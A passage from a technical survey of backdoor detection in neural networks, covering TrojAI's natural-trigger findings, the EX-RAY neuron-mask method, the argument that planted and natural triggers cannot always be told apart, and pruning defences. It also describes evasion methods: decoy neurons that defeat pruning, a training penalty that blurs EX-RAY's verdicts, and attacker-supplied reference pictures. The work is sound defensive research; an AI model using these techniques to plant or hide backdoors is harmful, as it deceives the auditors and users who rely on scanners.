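A different experiment gives better evidence that natural triggers exploit more than one kind of feature. The team retrained a CIFAR-10 model on pictures with freshly generated patches to teach it to ignore them. The success rate of newly generated patches fell from 95% to 27%, but composite triggers still worked 100% of the time. The model's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 93% to 91%, so it evidently hadn't needed the features that most of the patches exploited, and those features may well be accidents of the data. A composite trigger shows the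 model half of a real object, and training could not teach it to ignore that without making it worse at recognising the object.

### Forty per cent or three per cent?

In TrojAI's final report, testers took each team's best detector in a round and called a clean model a candidate for a natural vulnerability if at least half of those detectors misjudged it. In most of the first 12 rounds, between 4% and 14% of clean models were candidates, and the total was 126 of 1,730.

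In round 2, only 2 of the 72 clean models, or about 3%, were candidates. EX-RAY says that up to 40% of the round's clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones, but the two figures measure different things. The 40% matches the 218 of 552 training models that ABS flagged on its own at the 900-pixel limit. The 3% comes from a separate set of test models, where a model counted only if many different detectors made the same mistake.

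Detectors can each have many false positives without flagging the same models. If ten teams each wrongly flagged 20% of clean models at random, five or more teams would agree on only about 3% of the models. The teams had also tuned their best detectors to avoid false alarms, and some natural triggers that ABS could find may not have affected the other detectors.

A candidate may also have no natural trigger, though Reese and colleagues stress that their analysis could not establish this. Detectors can fail for other reasons. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports two false positives, both from models trained at a lower learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size eliminated them, and the test still flagged all 50 backdoored models.

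The TrojAI team looked for what the candidates had in common by comparing their training settings with those of 10,000 random groups, each with the same number of models. In round 5, which used text classifiers, half the candidates were trained on the same dataset out of 11, a collection of Amazon reviews of groceries and gourmet food. Those reviews might create natural triggers, or they might be so unlike the other datasets that the detectors worked badly on models trained on them. The team tested many settings separately and treated anything above the 95th percentile as significant, so a few would probably pass by chance.

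### Does adversarial training help?

Adversarial training was the setting that stood out most often. It trains a model on inputs altered to cause mistakes, so that the model learns to resist them. A number called epsilon limits the size of each alteration, and a larger epsilon gives stronger training. In rounds 4 and 5, the candidates tended to have larger epsilons than other clean models. Epsilon was the only setting that distinguished them in round 4, but in round 5 several others did too, including the method of adversarial training and the dataset. The pattern did not appear in every round, and detectors judged many models with strong adversarial training correctly.

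In EX-RAY, by contrast, Liu and colleagues report that IARPA introduced adversarial training in round 3 to push classes further apart and suppress natural triggers, because most teams had struggled with these triggers in round 2. With triggers of the same size allowed, ABS did flag a smaller share of clean models in round 3 than in round 2.

Both findings can be true, because EX-RAY compares two rounds using one scanner, while the final report compares models within a round using every team's detector. Adversarial training might remove some natural triggers and make the most strongly trained models look unusual to detectors trained on other models. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The share of clean models that at least half the teams misjudged rose from 3% in round 2 to 8% in round 3, then fell to 4% in round 4, but the rounds differed in other ways too.

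Tao and colleagues independently tested five adversarially trained ImageNet models. With small values of epsilon, their search still found patches that worked more than 70% of the time. At the largest value, 5, the patch had to be bigger than the limit allowed, so it no longer counted. That model classified only 56% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 76% for a normally trained one. Filter-like triggers worked 20% of the time at an epsilon of 1 but 60% of the time at an epsilon of 3. Adversarial training seems to suppress some natural triggers, but unreliably and with a considerable loss of accuracy.

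### Attacking clean and poisoned models with the same patches

The TrojAI testers also looked for natural triggers directly, by optimising patches to make each traffic-sign classifier from round 11 give one consistent wrong label. They tried three sizes of patch on the sign and three in the corner of the background, with five random starts for each. The small patches on the sign, which covered 5% to 15% of it, were the closest match to the planted polygon triggers.

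Large patches worked on nearly every model, probably because the model treated the patch as the main sign. Small patches in the background usually succeeded less than 20% of the time. Success rates were similar for clean and poisoned models, except that a few small and medium patches on the sign worked unusually well on poisoned ones.

Many of these exceptions were the planted triggers. The testers looked at the small patches that succeeded more than 80% of the time on poisoned models. Where a planted trigger diverted the starting class, 73% of these patches led to the same label as that trigger, and most looked like it. After the testers excluded every patch that shared a starting class or target label with a planted trigger, poisoned models were about as easy to attack as clean ones.

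They then replaced the optimised patches with black squares, random noise or an unfamiliar traffic sign. Black squares and noise had no effect in the background at any size. On the sign, small patches of noise or an unfamiliar sign almost always had success rates below 10%, while black ones occasionally did better. The pattern therefore mattered, since covering part of the sign was seldom enough.

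Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack. Planted triggers worked nearly 100% of the time, while small natural patches worked less than 80% of the time. That ceiling doesn't hold everywhere, since the 0.9% patch on ImageNet reached 94%. Reese and colleagues also conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not seem to distort the detectors' scores. That is reasonable for round 11, but the round was a poor test of this, because at least half the teams misclassified only one of its 108 clean models. Round 2, where ABS found so many natural triggers, could have given a different result.

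### Measuring a spurious correlation without a trigger

A final experiment dealt with accidents of the data, such as the soccer fields that a model might associate with schools. The TrojAI testers wanted a score for how strongly a model's errors depend on something that should be irrelevant to the label. They keep the true class fixed, split its pictures into two groups by some attribute, such as the time of day, and compare the error rates:

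S = (p − p′) / √(p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′))

Here p and p′ are the error rates in the two groups, n and n′ are the numbers of pictures, and p\* is the error rate for both groups together. If the attribute made no difference, S would usually lie between −2 and 2.

The team tried this on a classifier that sorted satellite photographs into about 60 kinds of place and was right 67% of the time. For military facilities, S was −14.3 when they compared pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning with the rest. It was −15.5 for longitudes from 30° to 60° east, where the model made fewer errors than elsewhere.

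These scores show that the differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't show that the differences are large. With error rates of 20% and 10%, S is about 2 for 100 pictures in each group and about 6.3 for 1,000. The team also tried many time windows and longitude bands and kept the most extreme result for each attribute. The calculation assumes that the attributes are independent of each other and of the class, which is doubtful for longitude and time of day in satellite pictures. Military bases may also look different in different parts of the world, so the model could be responding to the buildings rather than to anything spurious.

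The testers proposed checking whether models with high scores are also the ones that detectors wrongly flag, but left that experiment for future work.

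## Can comparing neurons tell a planted trigger from a natural one?

Antlers and the symbol on a blue octagon work as triggers because they already distinguish the target class from the victim class, whereas a yellow rectangle plays no part in telling airplanes from frogs. EX-RAY, Liu and colleagues' method, uses this difference to filter the results of a scanner such as ABS. For each trigger the scanner has reconstructed, it finds the neurons through which the trigger changes the label. If the same neurons separate the two classes on ordinary pictures, EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural.

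Reese and colleagues illustrate the idea with two people, Alex and Brian, whose faces differ only in the nose, so swapping the noses turns each face into the other. By this reasoning, a patch that makes a model mistake Alex for Brian is natural if it shows Brian's nose, and suspicious if it shows a pair of glasses.

### Swapping neurons between two classes

ABS changes one neuron at a time, while EX-RAY looks for the smallest group of neurons that accounts for the difference between two sets of pictures. Here a "neuron" is a whole feature map, usually in the second-to-last convolutional layer. A mask M describes the group, with one entry per neuron. An entry of 1 means that two pictures, one from each set, swap their values for that neuron, 0 means that each keeps its own, and a value in between blends the two.

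Let V be the victim class and T the target class, with one picture from each, x_v and x_t. As before, g is the part of the network up to the chosen layer and h is the rest. The mask must satisfy two conditions:

h(M × g(x_t) + (1 − M) × g(x_v)) = T

h(M × g(x_v) + (1 − M) × g(x_t)) = V

A mask works if swapping the values of the neurons it selects between the victim picture and the target picture gives each picture the other's label. Some mask always works, because swapping every neuron's value swaps the labels. Liu and colleagues call the smallest mask that works the *differential feature mask*.

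An invented network that tells deer from horses has a layer of five neurons. The horse logit is the sum of the mane neuron's activation and the sticker neuron's activation, and the deer logit is the antler neuron's activation. The other two neurons affect neither logit.

| Picture | Mane | Antlers | Legs | Sticker | Grass | Horse logit | Deer logit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 5 | deer |
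| Horse | 8 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 1 | horse |
| Deer with a horse's head pasted over its own | 7 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 1 | horse |
| Deer with a yellow sticker | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 5 | horse |

Deer is the victim class and horse is the target. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example swaps whole neurons and never blends them.

| Neurons swapped between the deer and the horse | Deer picture becomes | Horse picture becomes |
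|---|---|---|
| Mane | horse (8 against 5) | still horse (2 against 1) |
| Antlers | horse (2 against 1) | still horse (8 against 5) |
| Mane and antlers | horse (8 against 1) | deer (5 against 2) |

The smallest mask that works in both directions contains the mane and antler neurons. It excludes the grass neuron, which also differs between the pictures, because the later layers don't use it.

To find the mask in a real network, EX-RAY minimises

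loss = sum(M) + w₁ × E₁ + w₂ × E₂

E₁ and E₂ measure how far the network is from meeting each condition. The weight on each error is large while that error is above a threshold and small once it falls below. The search starts with every mask entry at 1, so both conditions hold initially, and then shrinks the mask as far as it can while both still hold.

With m pictures in each class, there are m² possible pairs, and using them all would make the search slow. EX-RAY pairs the pictures at random so that each appears once, and looks for one mask that works on all m pairs.

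### Why the swap has to work in both directions

In the example, the deer picture becomes a "horse" if it is given either the horse's mane value or the horse's low antler value. A search that tested only this direction could pick either neuron. The pasted horse's head also changes both neurons, and again either change alone is enough. A one-way search might therefore pick the mane neuron when comparing the two classes and the antler neuron when examining the pasted head. The two masks would then share no neurons, so a natural trigger would look planted.

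The ambiguity arises because a picture can lose its label either when the features of the target class become stronger or when those of its own class become weaker. Requiring the swap to work in both directions makes the mask include both kinds of feature.

In a clean model from TrojAI's third round, Liu and colleagues found that ABS had reconstructed a patch resembling the symbol on the target sign. The one-way masks for the classes and for the patch shared only one entry, while the two-way masks shared many.

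### Comparing the two masks

EX-RAY computes one mask, M₁, between clean victim pictures and clean target pictures. It computes another, M₂, between the victim pictures and the same pictures with the reconstructed trigger added. The trigger counts as natural if

sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > β × min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂))

where the first minimum is taken entry by entry and β is usually 0.8. In other words, the overlap must exceed 80% of the smaller mask.

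For the pasted horse's head, M₂ contains the mane and antler neurons, as M₁ does. The overlap is 2, above the threshold of 1.6, so EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural. For the sticker, M₂ contains only the sticker neuron. The overlap is 0, so EX-RAY treats the trigger as planted.

Two masks can also differ because several groups of neurons have the same effect, or because the search used too few pictures. EX-RAY therefore runs a second test with the masks exchanged. It uses M₂ to swap values between the two classes, and M₁ to swap values between pictures with and without the trigger. If all four label changes succeed on more than 80% of the pictures, the trigger counts as natural even if the masks overlap little. In the example, the sticker fails this test too, because the sticker neuron is 0 for both the deer and the horse, so swapping it changes nothing.

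EX-RAY classifies a model as clean if every trigger that the scanner found in it is natural. It can only clear models that the scanner flagged, so it can't catch a backdoor that the scanner missed.

The overlap rule seems weakest for classes that differ in many ways. If M₁ covered nine tenths of the layer, almost any trigger's mask would fall mostly inside it.

### Results on TrojAI models

Liu and colleagues ran ABS on the training models from three TrojAI rounds, with size limits loose enough to catch most backdoors, and then applied EX-RAY. They also tested 24 ImageNet models. Each cell shows the result for ABS alone, then with EX-RAY.

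| Models | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygon triggers | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 | 0.710 → 0.883 |
| Round 2, filter triggers | 260 → 204 of 276 | 293 → 32 of 552 | 0.626 → 0.874 |
| Round 3, polygon triggers | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 | 0.702 → 0.870 |
| Round 3, filter triggers | 213 → 149 of 252 | 334 → 39 of 504 | 0.528 → 0.812 |
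| Round 4, polygon triggers | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 | 0.442 → 0.859 |
| Round 4, filter triggers | 331 → 242 of 361 | 376 → 46 of 504 | 0.531 → 0.809 |
| ImageNet, patch triggers | 7 → 7 of 7 | 7 → 0 of 17 | 0.708 → 1.000 |

EX-RAY removed between 78% and 100% of the false positives, so most of the patterns that ABS had found in clean models evidently acted through neurons that also separate the classes. This is good evidence that natural and planted triggers tend to differ inside the network, at least for the kinds of trigger TrojAI used.

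The gain in accuracy looks larger than it is because clean models outnumber backdoored ones. In round 4, a scanner that labeled every model clean would score 0.779 on the polygon test, well above ABS alone and not far below EX-RAY. When backdoored and clean models count equally, accuracy still rises substantially, from 0.76 to 0.84 in round 2 and from 0.63 to 0.81 in round 4.

EX-RAY also causes more backdoors to be missed. In round 2, the number of missed polygon backdoors rose from 22 to 78. The worst result was on the filter triggers of round 3, where EX-RAY dismissed 30% of the backdoored models that ABS had correctly flagged.

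Whether that is a good trade depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 have one. At the round 2 rates, ABS alone would flag about 9 of them along with 391 clean models, while ABS with EX-RAY would flag about 7 of them and 34 clean models. An investigator who can examine only 50 models would much prefer the shorter list. Someone vetting a single model for a critical system might accept a higher risk of a false alarm to reduce the risk of missing a backdoor.

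The figures in the table are probably a little optimistic, because they come from the reported settings for trigger size and filter strength that gave the highest accuracy on the same models.

The TrojAI leaderboard avoids this problem because the team tuned the system on the training models and IARPA scored it on hidden test models. Adding EX-RAY to ABS raised the AUC from 0.736 to 0.892 in round 2, from 0.822 to 0.900 in round 3, and from 0.549 to 0.902 in round 4. TrojAI ranked entries by cross-entropy loss, which penalizes confident wrong answers and is 0.69 for a detector that always gives a probability of 50%. ABS with EX-RAY scored about 0.32 each time, which put it first in rounds 2 and 4 and second in round 3. ABS alone scored 0.685 in round 2, barely better than always answering 50%, and 0.894 in round 4, which is worse.

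EX-RAY also works with other scanners. With Neural Cleanse on the round 2 models, it reduced false positives from 332 to 73, but it also reduced correct detections from 180 to 127. It took 95 seconds per model on average, compared with 337 for ABS.

### Simpler comparisons

Measuring the distance between the activations of a victim picture and a target picture is not enough to tell a planted trigger from a natural one. A natural trigger should make the victim picture look like the target picture inside the network, so we would expect a smaller distance than for a planted trigger. But in two of the round 2 models, the distance was 0.59 for the planted trigger in a backdoored model and 0.74 for the natural trigger in the clean model with the blue octagons. A raw distance includes differences that don't matter to the label, like the grass in the example.

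Liu and colleagues also tried attribution methods, which estimate how much each neuron contributed to a label, and compared only the top 10% of neurons. The distances for the same two models were then 0.22 and 0.21. Attribution finds neurons that matter to a class, but many of them may matter equally to the other class.

| Method, on the round 2 polygon models | Backdoored models found (of 276) | Clean models flagged (of 552) | Accuracy |
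|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between all activations | 188 | 93 | 0.782 |
| Network Dissection, which selects neurons by image region | 180 | 58 | 0.814 |
| DeepLIFT (attribution) | 152 | 11 | 0.837 |
| Occlusion (attribution) | 173 | 24 | 0.847 |
| One-way swap, victim to target | 157 | 19 | 0.833 |
| EX-RAY | 198 | 19 | 0.883 |

Swapping in both directions found 41 more backdoored models than the one-way version, with the same number of false positives. The advantage was smaller on the round 2 filter triggers, where DeepLIFT reached 0.869 and EX-RAY 0.874, and on the ImageNet models, where even the plain distance made no errors. Checking a trigger against the target class's features seems to account for much of the improvement, with the two-way swap adding more in some rounds than in others.

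### Large triggers

A scanner that filters out most of the natural triggers it finds can search for much larger patterns. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) presents the same method chiefly as a way to detect large and complex triggers.

The EX-RAY experiments covered the composite and reflection attacks from the last section, along with a clean-label, hidden-trigger attack. This third attack subtly alters pictures of the target class so that their activations resemble those of pictures with the trigger.

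| Attack | Backdoored models found, ABS → with EX-RAY | Clean models flagged, ABS → with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|
| Composite (CIFAR-10) | 5 → 5 of 5 | 20 → 4 of 20 |
| Reflection (CIFAR-10) | 5 → 5 of 5 | 17 → 3 of 20 |
| Hidden trigger (ImageNet) | 6 → 5 of 6 | 16 → 3 of 17 |

In one composite attack, a car combined with an airplane produced the label "bird". The reconstructed trigger had wheels, a natural feature of cars but not birds, so EX-RAY classified it as planted. It discarded natural triggers, including one that looked like a dog for the target "dog" and one that looked like a pair of jeans for the target "jeans". EX-RAY can therefore detect a planted trigger that is an ordinary object if the object belongs to a class other than the target. These experiments included only 16 backdoored models, and their triggers generally had little in common with the target class.

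### When the trigger resembles the target class

EX-RAY misclassified one backdoored TrojAI model as clean because the trigger had so much in common with the difference between the victim and target classes. The two classes were signs that differed mainly in border colour, one red and the other white, and the trigger was a red polygon. This was probably a coincidence, since TrojAI's testers weren't trying to evade EX-RAY, but an attacker who knew the method could choose such a trigger deliberately.

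EX-RAY made the opposite error on the clean model for which ABS found a patch that looked like neither sign. The patch's mask didn't match the difference between the classes, so EX-RAY didn't reject the false alarm.

Liu and colleagues also designed an attack on their own method. They trained a CIFAR-10 model with a patch trigger and penalized differences between its activations on triggered pictures and on pictures of the target class. They then tested whether ABS with EX-RAY could distinguish this model from 20 clean ones.

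| Weight of the penalty | Accuracy on clean pictures | Attack success rate | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 99% | 0% |
| 10 | 88% | 99% | 20% |
| 100 | 87% | 99% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 97% | 65% |

The system caught the backdoored model every time, but with more and more false positives, and by the last row it was of little use. By then the attack had also lowered accuracy by seven points, which a buyer might notice. But even the middle rows suggest that an attacker can make planted and natural triggers slightly harder to tell apart with almost no loss of accuracy.

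The same paper suggests that trying to remove the triggers could also help distinguish the two kinds. The team took five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models, stamped reconstructed triggers on pictures while keeping the correct labels, and trained the models further on them. They then measured how large a trigger had to be to work again. The average size rose from 19 to 97 for planted backdoors, but only from 26 to 60 for natural ones. Accuracy fell by 1.0 point in the backdoored models and 2.8 points in the clean ones. Planted triggers are apparently easier to remove than features the model needs. The evidence from ten models is only suggestive, and Liu and colleagues warn that trigger size may be a poor measure of repair for more complex triggers.

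### One watermark, two verdicts

A spurious correlation, such as the photo agency's watermark on many of the horse pictures, is a harder test of the criterion than antlers or stickers. Liu and colleagues did not test such a case, so what follows is a deduction from the method's rules.

In a variant of the same five-neuron network, the sticker neuron responds to the watermark instead. Adding the watermark to a deer picture raises that neuron from 0 to 6 and changes the label to "horse". ABS reconstructs the watermark as a trigger, and its mask M₂ contains only the watermark neuron.

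Suppose the investigator's clean horse pictures also carry the watermark. A horse then has a horse logit of 8 + 6 = 14. To turn it into a deer, EX-RAY has to swap the mane, antlers and watermark neurons, because the horse logit stays too high if any one of them is left out. M₁ contains all three, so M₂ lies entirely inside it and the trigger is natural.

Now suppose the investigator uses their own photos of horses, and none has a watermark. The watermark neuron is 0 for both classes, so M₁ contains only the mane and the antlers, as before. The overlap is 0, and EX-RAY treats the trigger as planted.

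| Clean horse pictures | M₁ | M₂ | Overlap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the watermark | mane, antlers, watermark | watermark | 1 | natural |
| Without the watermark | mane, antlers | watermark | 0 | planted |

Both rows use the same model and the same trigger. EX-RAY measures whether a trigger is part of the difference between two sets of pictures. Whether this reveals the trigger's origin depends on which pictures the investigator has.

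When few pictures are available, the result can depend on chance. If half of all horse pictures carry the watermark, a random sample of two would contain no watermarked pictures a quarter of the time, and a sample of five about 3% of the time. TrojAI's fourth round included samples that small.

An attacker who supplies the "clean" pictures along with the model could exploit the same weakness by leaving the trigger on some pictures of the target class. Getting the pictures from elsewhere would prevent this, but would also make innocent watermarks look planted. In both cases, the comparison has no separate label for spurious correlations, so an investigator may overlook the model's reliance on a watermark if the result is "natural", or accuse an honest supplier if it is "planted".

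Access to the training data would help, because an investigator could count how often the watermark appears with each label. *Securing Code Understanding* reports a similar check on models that read computer code. Some reconstructed triggers contained tokens (words or fragments of code) that stood out statistically in the biased training data, and removing those tokens weakened a trigger much more than removing others did. But a high count for one label would also be consistent with poisoning, which works by creating such a link. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) found only a few studies that treat poisoning as a kind of spurious correlation, and suggests that methods for either problem could help with the other.

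### The argument that no test can succeed

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that the difficulty of telling a planted trigger from a natural one is fundamental. In one experiment, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged, since they were still correct. A model trained on the altered dataset was more likely to predict "cat" when a hat was added to a picture of something else.

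The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An attacker may use any pattern as a trigger, including one that occurs naturally, such as a hat.
2. Nobody has a precise description of what natural collections of photographs contain, so nobody can rule out a collection in which many cats wear hats.
3. A poisoned training set may therefore look exactly like one that nobody tampered with.
4. Without further assumptions, no method can tell which of the two it has been given.

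The conclusion also applies to scanners. If an attacker and an eccentric photographer produced identical training sets, the same training procedure would produce identical models. A scanner that examines only the model would have to classify both the same way, so it would be wrong about one of them. EX-RAY, for example, should classify the hat as planted in both cases if it is given clean pictures of bareheaded cats.

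This reasoning seems correct, but it rules out only methods that work without assumptions. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must make some. They note that some existing defences assume that poisoned pictures form a separate cluster inside the network, while others assume that the trigger is small or that poisoned pictures don't help the model to classify clean ones. An attacker can violate each of these assumptions. EX-RAY assumes that the trigger's features are not among those that separate the victim class from the target class.

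The best reply is that violating this assumption has drawbacks for the attacker. A backdoor that responds to hats activates whenever somebody happens to wear one, so the model's owner may notice, and anyone who discovers this can use it. An attacker who wants a secret trigger that nobody sets off by accident has good reason to choose a rare pattern unrelated to the target class, which is the kind that EX-RAY can recognise. The reply is weaker for attackers who want a trigger that looks innocent in the street or who don't mind people occasionally setting it off by accident.

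*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses a mathematical game in which an attacker alters a function so that it behaves differently on one input, the trigger, and almost nowhere else. The defender must recognise the trigger when it arrives. Defence is possible because the attacker's strategy must work for a randomly chosen trigger, a constraint that prevents the attacker from picking whichever input would be easiest to hide.

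With unlimited computing power, whether the defender can win depends essentially on how flexible the class of functions is, as measured by its VC dimension. With limited computing power, the defender can win whenever the class is efficiently learnable from random examples. But Christiano and colleagues show, using a cryptographic technique for disguising programs, that no efficient defence works in general for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, which is broad enough to describe neural networks. The game also differs from scanning, because the defender judges one input at a time and doesn't have to decide whether a feature is natural. These results support the general point that limits on the attacker can make defence possible, but they don't support EX-RAY's particular assumption.

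Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one more picture with that feature to the training set changes the model's output on pictures that have it. They argue that if a natural feature were stronger than the planted one, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the planted one.

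Estimating feature strength involved training 100,000 models for each of eight attacks, each model on a random half of a poisoned CIFAR-10 training set. For seven of the attacks, feature strength identified the poisoned pictures with an AUC of at least 0.97. For the eighth, the AUC was 0.61, because the set contained so many poisoned pictures that models fully learned the trigger from half of it, and one more picture made no difference. Training on 30% of the set instead raised the AUC to 0.99.

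Removing the highest-scoring pictures and retraining largely disabled all eight attacks. In one, accuracy on pictures with the trigger rose from 20% to 85%. However, this requires the training data and a lot of computing power, and a scanner usually has neither. It also doesn't show whether someone planted the strongest feature, because the method would remove that feature either way.

### Searching outside the class's own features

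EX-RAY lets a scanner find natural triggers and then discards them. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, instead steer the scanner away from them during the search. They reason that a backdoor's target class gets its high score from both the trigger and the class's natural features, while other classes have only natural features. Suppressing those features should make the other classes' scores collapse, so that the target's score stands out.

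They show this for a simple linear classifier, in which the score of class k on input y is w_k · y. For an ordinary class, training makes w_k a weighted sum of its own examples. For the target class, w_t also includes a multiple of b, an example with the trigger. If the search is limited to inputs at right angles to all of a class's clean examples, an ordinary class scores exactly 0, while the target class's score comes only from the part of b at right angles to its clean examples.

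For instance, suppose all clean examples lie along the first of two axes, and the weights are (3.5, 0) for an ordinary class and (3, 2) for the target class. Among all inputs of length 1, the highest possible scores are 3.5 for the ordinary class and about 3.6 for the target, which are too close to identify the target. Among inputs of length 1 that lie along the second axis, the highest scores are 0 and 2.

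For a neural network, the method uses ten clean pictures per class to learn a mask over the activations of the last convolutional layer. The mask must let the network recognise the class from the neurons inside it but not from the rest. The scanner then searches for a trigger as usual, but adds a penalty when the activations resemble the class's masked features.

Yang and colleagues added this penalty to several scanners, including the one from *MM-BD*. They planted CIFAR-10 backdoors that make a model misclassify images from a single class, poisoning only as much data as each attack needed to work. Each figure covers ten models, each scanned five times.

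| Test | MM-BD alone | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean models correctly passed | 86% | 96% |
| Patch triggers detected | 66% | 96% |
| Chessboard triggers detected | 32% | 78% |
| Blended triggers detected | 52% | 84% |
| Triggers that vary with the picture detected | 10% | 48% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) detected | 0% | 20% |

For MM-BD, the penalty both improved detection and reduced false positives, whereas EX-RAY improved one only by worsening the other. The penalty helped Neural Cleanse less. It detected more backdoors of most kinds, but the share of clean CIFAR-10 models it judged clean fell from 72% to 70%. There were only ten clean models, so small differences in that share mean little.

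In a test by Yang and colleagues, the scanner usually detected a backdoor whose trigger consisted of the target class's own features, although the penalty should fail on such triggers, as EX-RAY did with the red polygon. The trigger was a dog's face and the target class was "dog". They blended a different random piece of the face into each poisoned picture, so that the model would see all of it during training. At the strongest blend, the triggered pictures resembled dogs inside the network almost as much as dogs resembled each other, with average similarities of 0.64 and 0.67, and the scanner detected the backdoor 90% of the time.

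The similarity scores don't explain this surprisingly good result. Perhaps the model also learned a feature that real dogs lack, such as the edges of a pasted square. If so, an attacker might make the trigger harder to detect by blending the face in more carefully. The experiment suggests that a trigger can share most of its features with the target class and still be detectable from the rest.

Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. A search for words that make a model classify a review as positive will find many words of praise, even if the model has no backdoor. *CSO-LLM* (2026) therefore recommends excluding words typical of the target class from the search. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) states the underlying assumption that a trigger meant to escape notice should not contain features of the target class. Excluding words of praise would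 not necessarily exclude "tomatoes", the word that flipped the clean film-review model of Tao and colleagues. As with the watermark, that would depend on whether the reviews used to identify typical words contain the same quirk as the training data.

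## Does switching off suspect neurons remove a backdoor, and what does that prove?

A defender who suspects a backdoor can switch off neurons without first searching for a trigger. Researchers call this *pruning* when the neurons stay off permanently. If the defender picks the right neurons, the trigger should stop working while the classifier still labels ordinary pictures as before. Picking them is difficult without having seen the trigger, and the main pruning methods use different criteria to identify backdoor neurons.

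### Silence on clean data

A neuron that only detects an attacker's sticker should stay inactive until the sticker appears. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, scored each neuron k by its average activation over N clean inputs:

score(k) = (1/N) × sum over x of aₖ(x)

They pruned the last convolutional layer in order, lowest score first, and stopped when accuracy on clean inputs had dropped too far.

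They tried this on a face recogniser with a pair of sunglasses as the trigger, a recogniser of spoken digits with a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector with a sticky note. The first neurons pruned responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changed nothing. Pruning then removed neurons that only the trigger activated, and the attack success rate fell sharply. After that, it removed neurons needed to classify clean inputs. The attacks kept working until 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned, so these layers had a lot of spare capacity. When they allowed a loss of about 4% in clean accuracy, the attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

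An attacker who expects this defence can get around it. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a clean network, pruned its silent neurons, and trained the backdoor into the neurons that remained. They then put the silent neurons back as decoys, lowering their constants to keep them silent. A defender who prunes the quietest neurons first removes these decoys before reaching the neurons that carry the backdoor. On the face recogniser, the backdoor failed only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. The same neurons can handle both clean and triggered inputs because a neuron can respond at different strengths. It might reach 3 on an ordinary face and 40 on the sunglasses, and later layers could treat the two levels differently.

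The team responded by pruning the network and then *fine-tuning* it, which means training it a little more on clean data. Fine-tuning alone often fails against an ordinary backdoor, because training adjusts a neuron's weights only if some input activates it, and clean data doesn't activate the backdoor neurons. On the speech network, fine-tuning alone left the attack success rate at 44%, compared with 2% for pruning followed by fine-tuning. Doing both also reduced the decoy attack's success rate on that network from 78% to 0%.

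Whether a neuron is silent depends on the defender's pictures, and so do EX-RAY's results. A neuron that detects the photo agency's watermark is silent if none of those pictures has the watermark.

### Sensitivity to adversarial changes

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, try to activate the silent neurons without a trigger. They multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its constant by 1 + ξ, which gives

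activation = relu((1 + δ) × (w · h) + (1 + ξ) × b)

where h is the list of activations in the previous layer, w the neuron's weights and b its constant. Each δ and ξ must lie between −ε and ε. The search adjusts all the neurons at once to cause as many errors as possible on clean pictures.

Suppose w · h is 3 on a clean picture and b is −3.5. The neuron computes relu(−0.5), so it is off. With ε = 0.4, the search can raise w · h to 4.2 and b to −2.1, so the neuron outputs 2.1 even though the picture contains no trigger.

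On CIFAR-10, backdoored models made more errors than a clean one at every ε, and most of the wrong labels were the attacker's target label. To choose which neurons to prune, Wu and Wang give each neuron a mask value between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and minimise

α × (error with masked weights) + (1 − α) × (error with masked weights under the worst perturbation)

The first term protects neurons that the model needs, while the second favours removing neurons that a perturbation can exploit. The team set α to 0.2 and pruned every neuron whose mask value ended below 0.2.

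With 500 clean pictures and no fine-tuning, this reduced the average attack success rate over six attacks from 98% to 1%, while accuracy fell by 1.5 points. In a small digit-reading network, pruning two neurons in the second layer cut the rate to 0.4%. Pruning 150 neurons in a later layer left it at 4.4% and reduced accuracy much more, so the defender's choice of layer matters a great deal.

The clean model was also sensitive, though less so, and Wu and Wang suspect that some sensitive neurons in backdoored models have nothing to do with the trigger. A more thorough search can also make pruning less effective. With a large ε and one search step, they pruned 233 neurons and the attack success rate was 0.5%. With ten steps, they pruned 296 neurons, but the attack success rate was 31%. Their explanation is that so many neurons then look suspicious that the method can no longer pick out the right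 ones.

### A large bound on a channel's response

A small patch that changes a label must have a large effect somewhere in the network. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, therefore look for channels that could respond very strongly to a small change in the input. The measure is a channel's *Lipschitz constant*, the smallest number L for which

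‖Fₖ(x) − Fₖ(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. Here Fₖ is the channel's output and the double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers. The weights alone give an upper bound:

L ≤ ‖wₖ‖ × σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(Wₗ₋₁)

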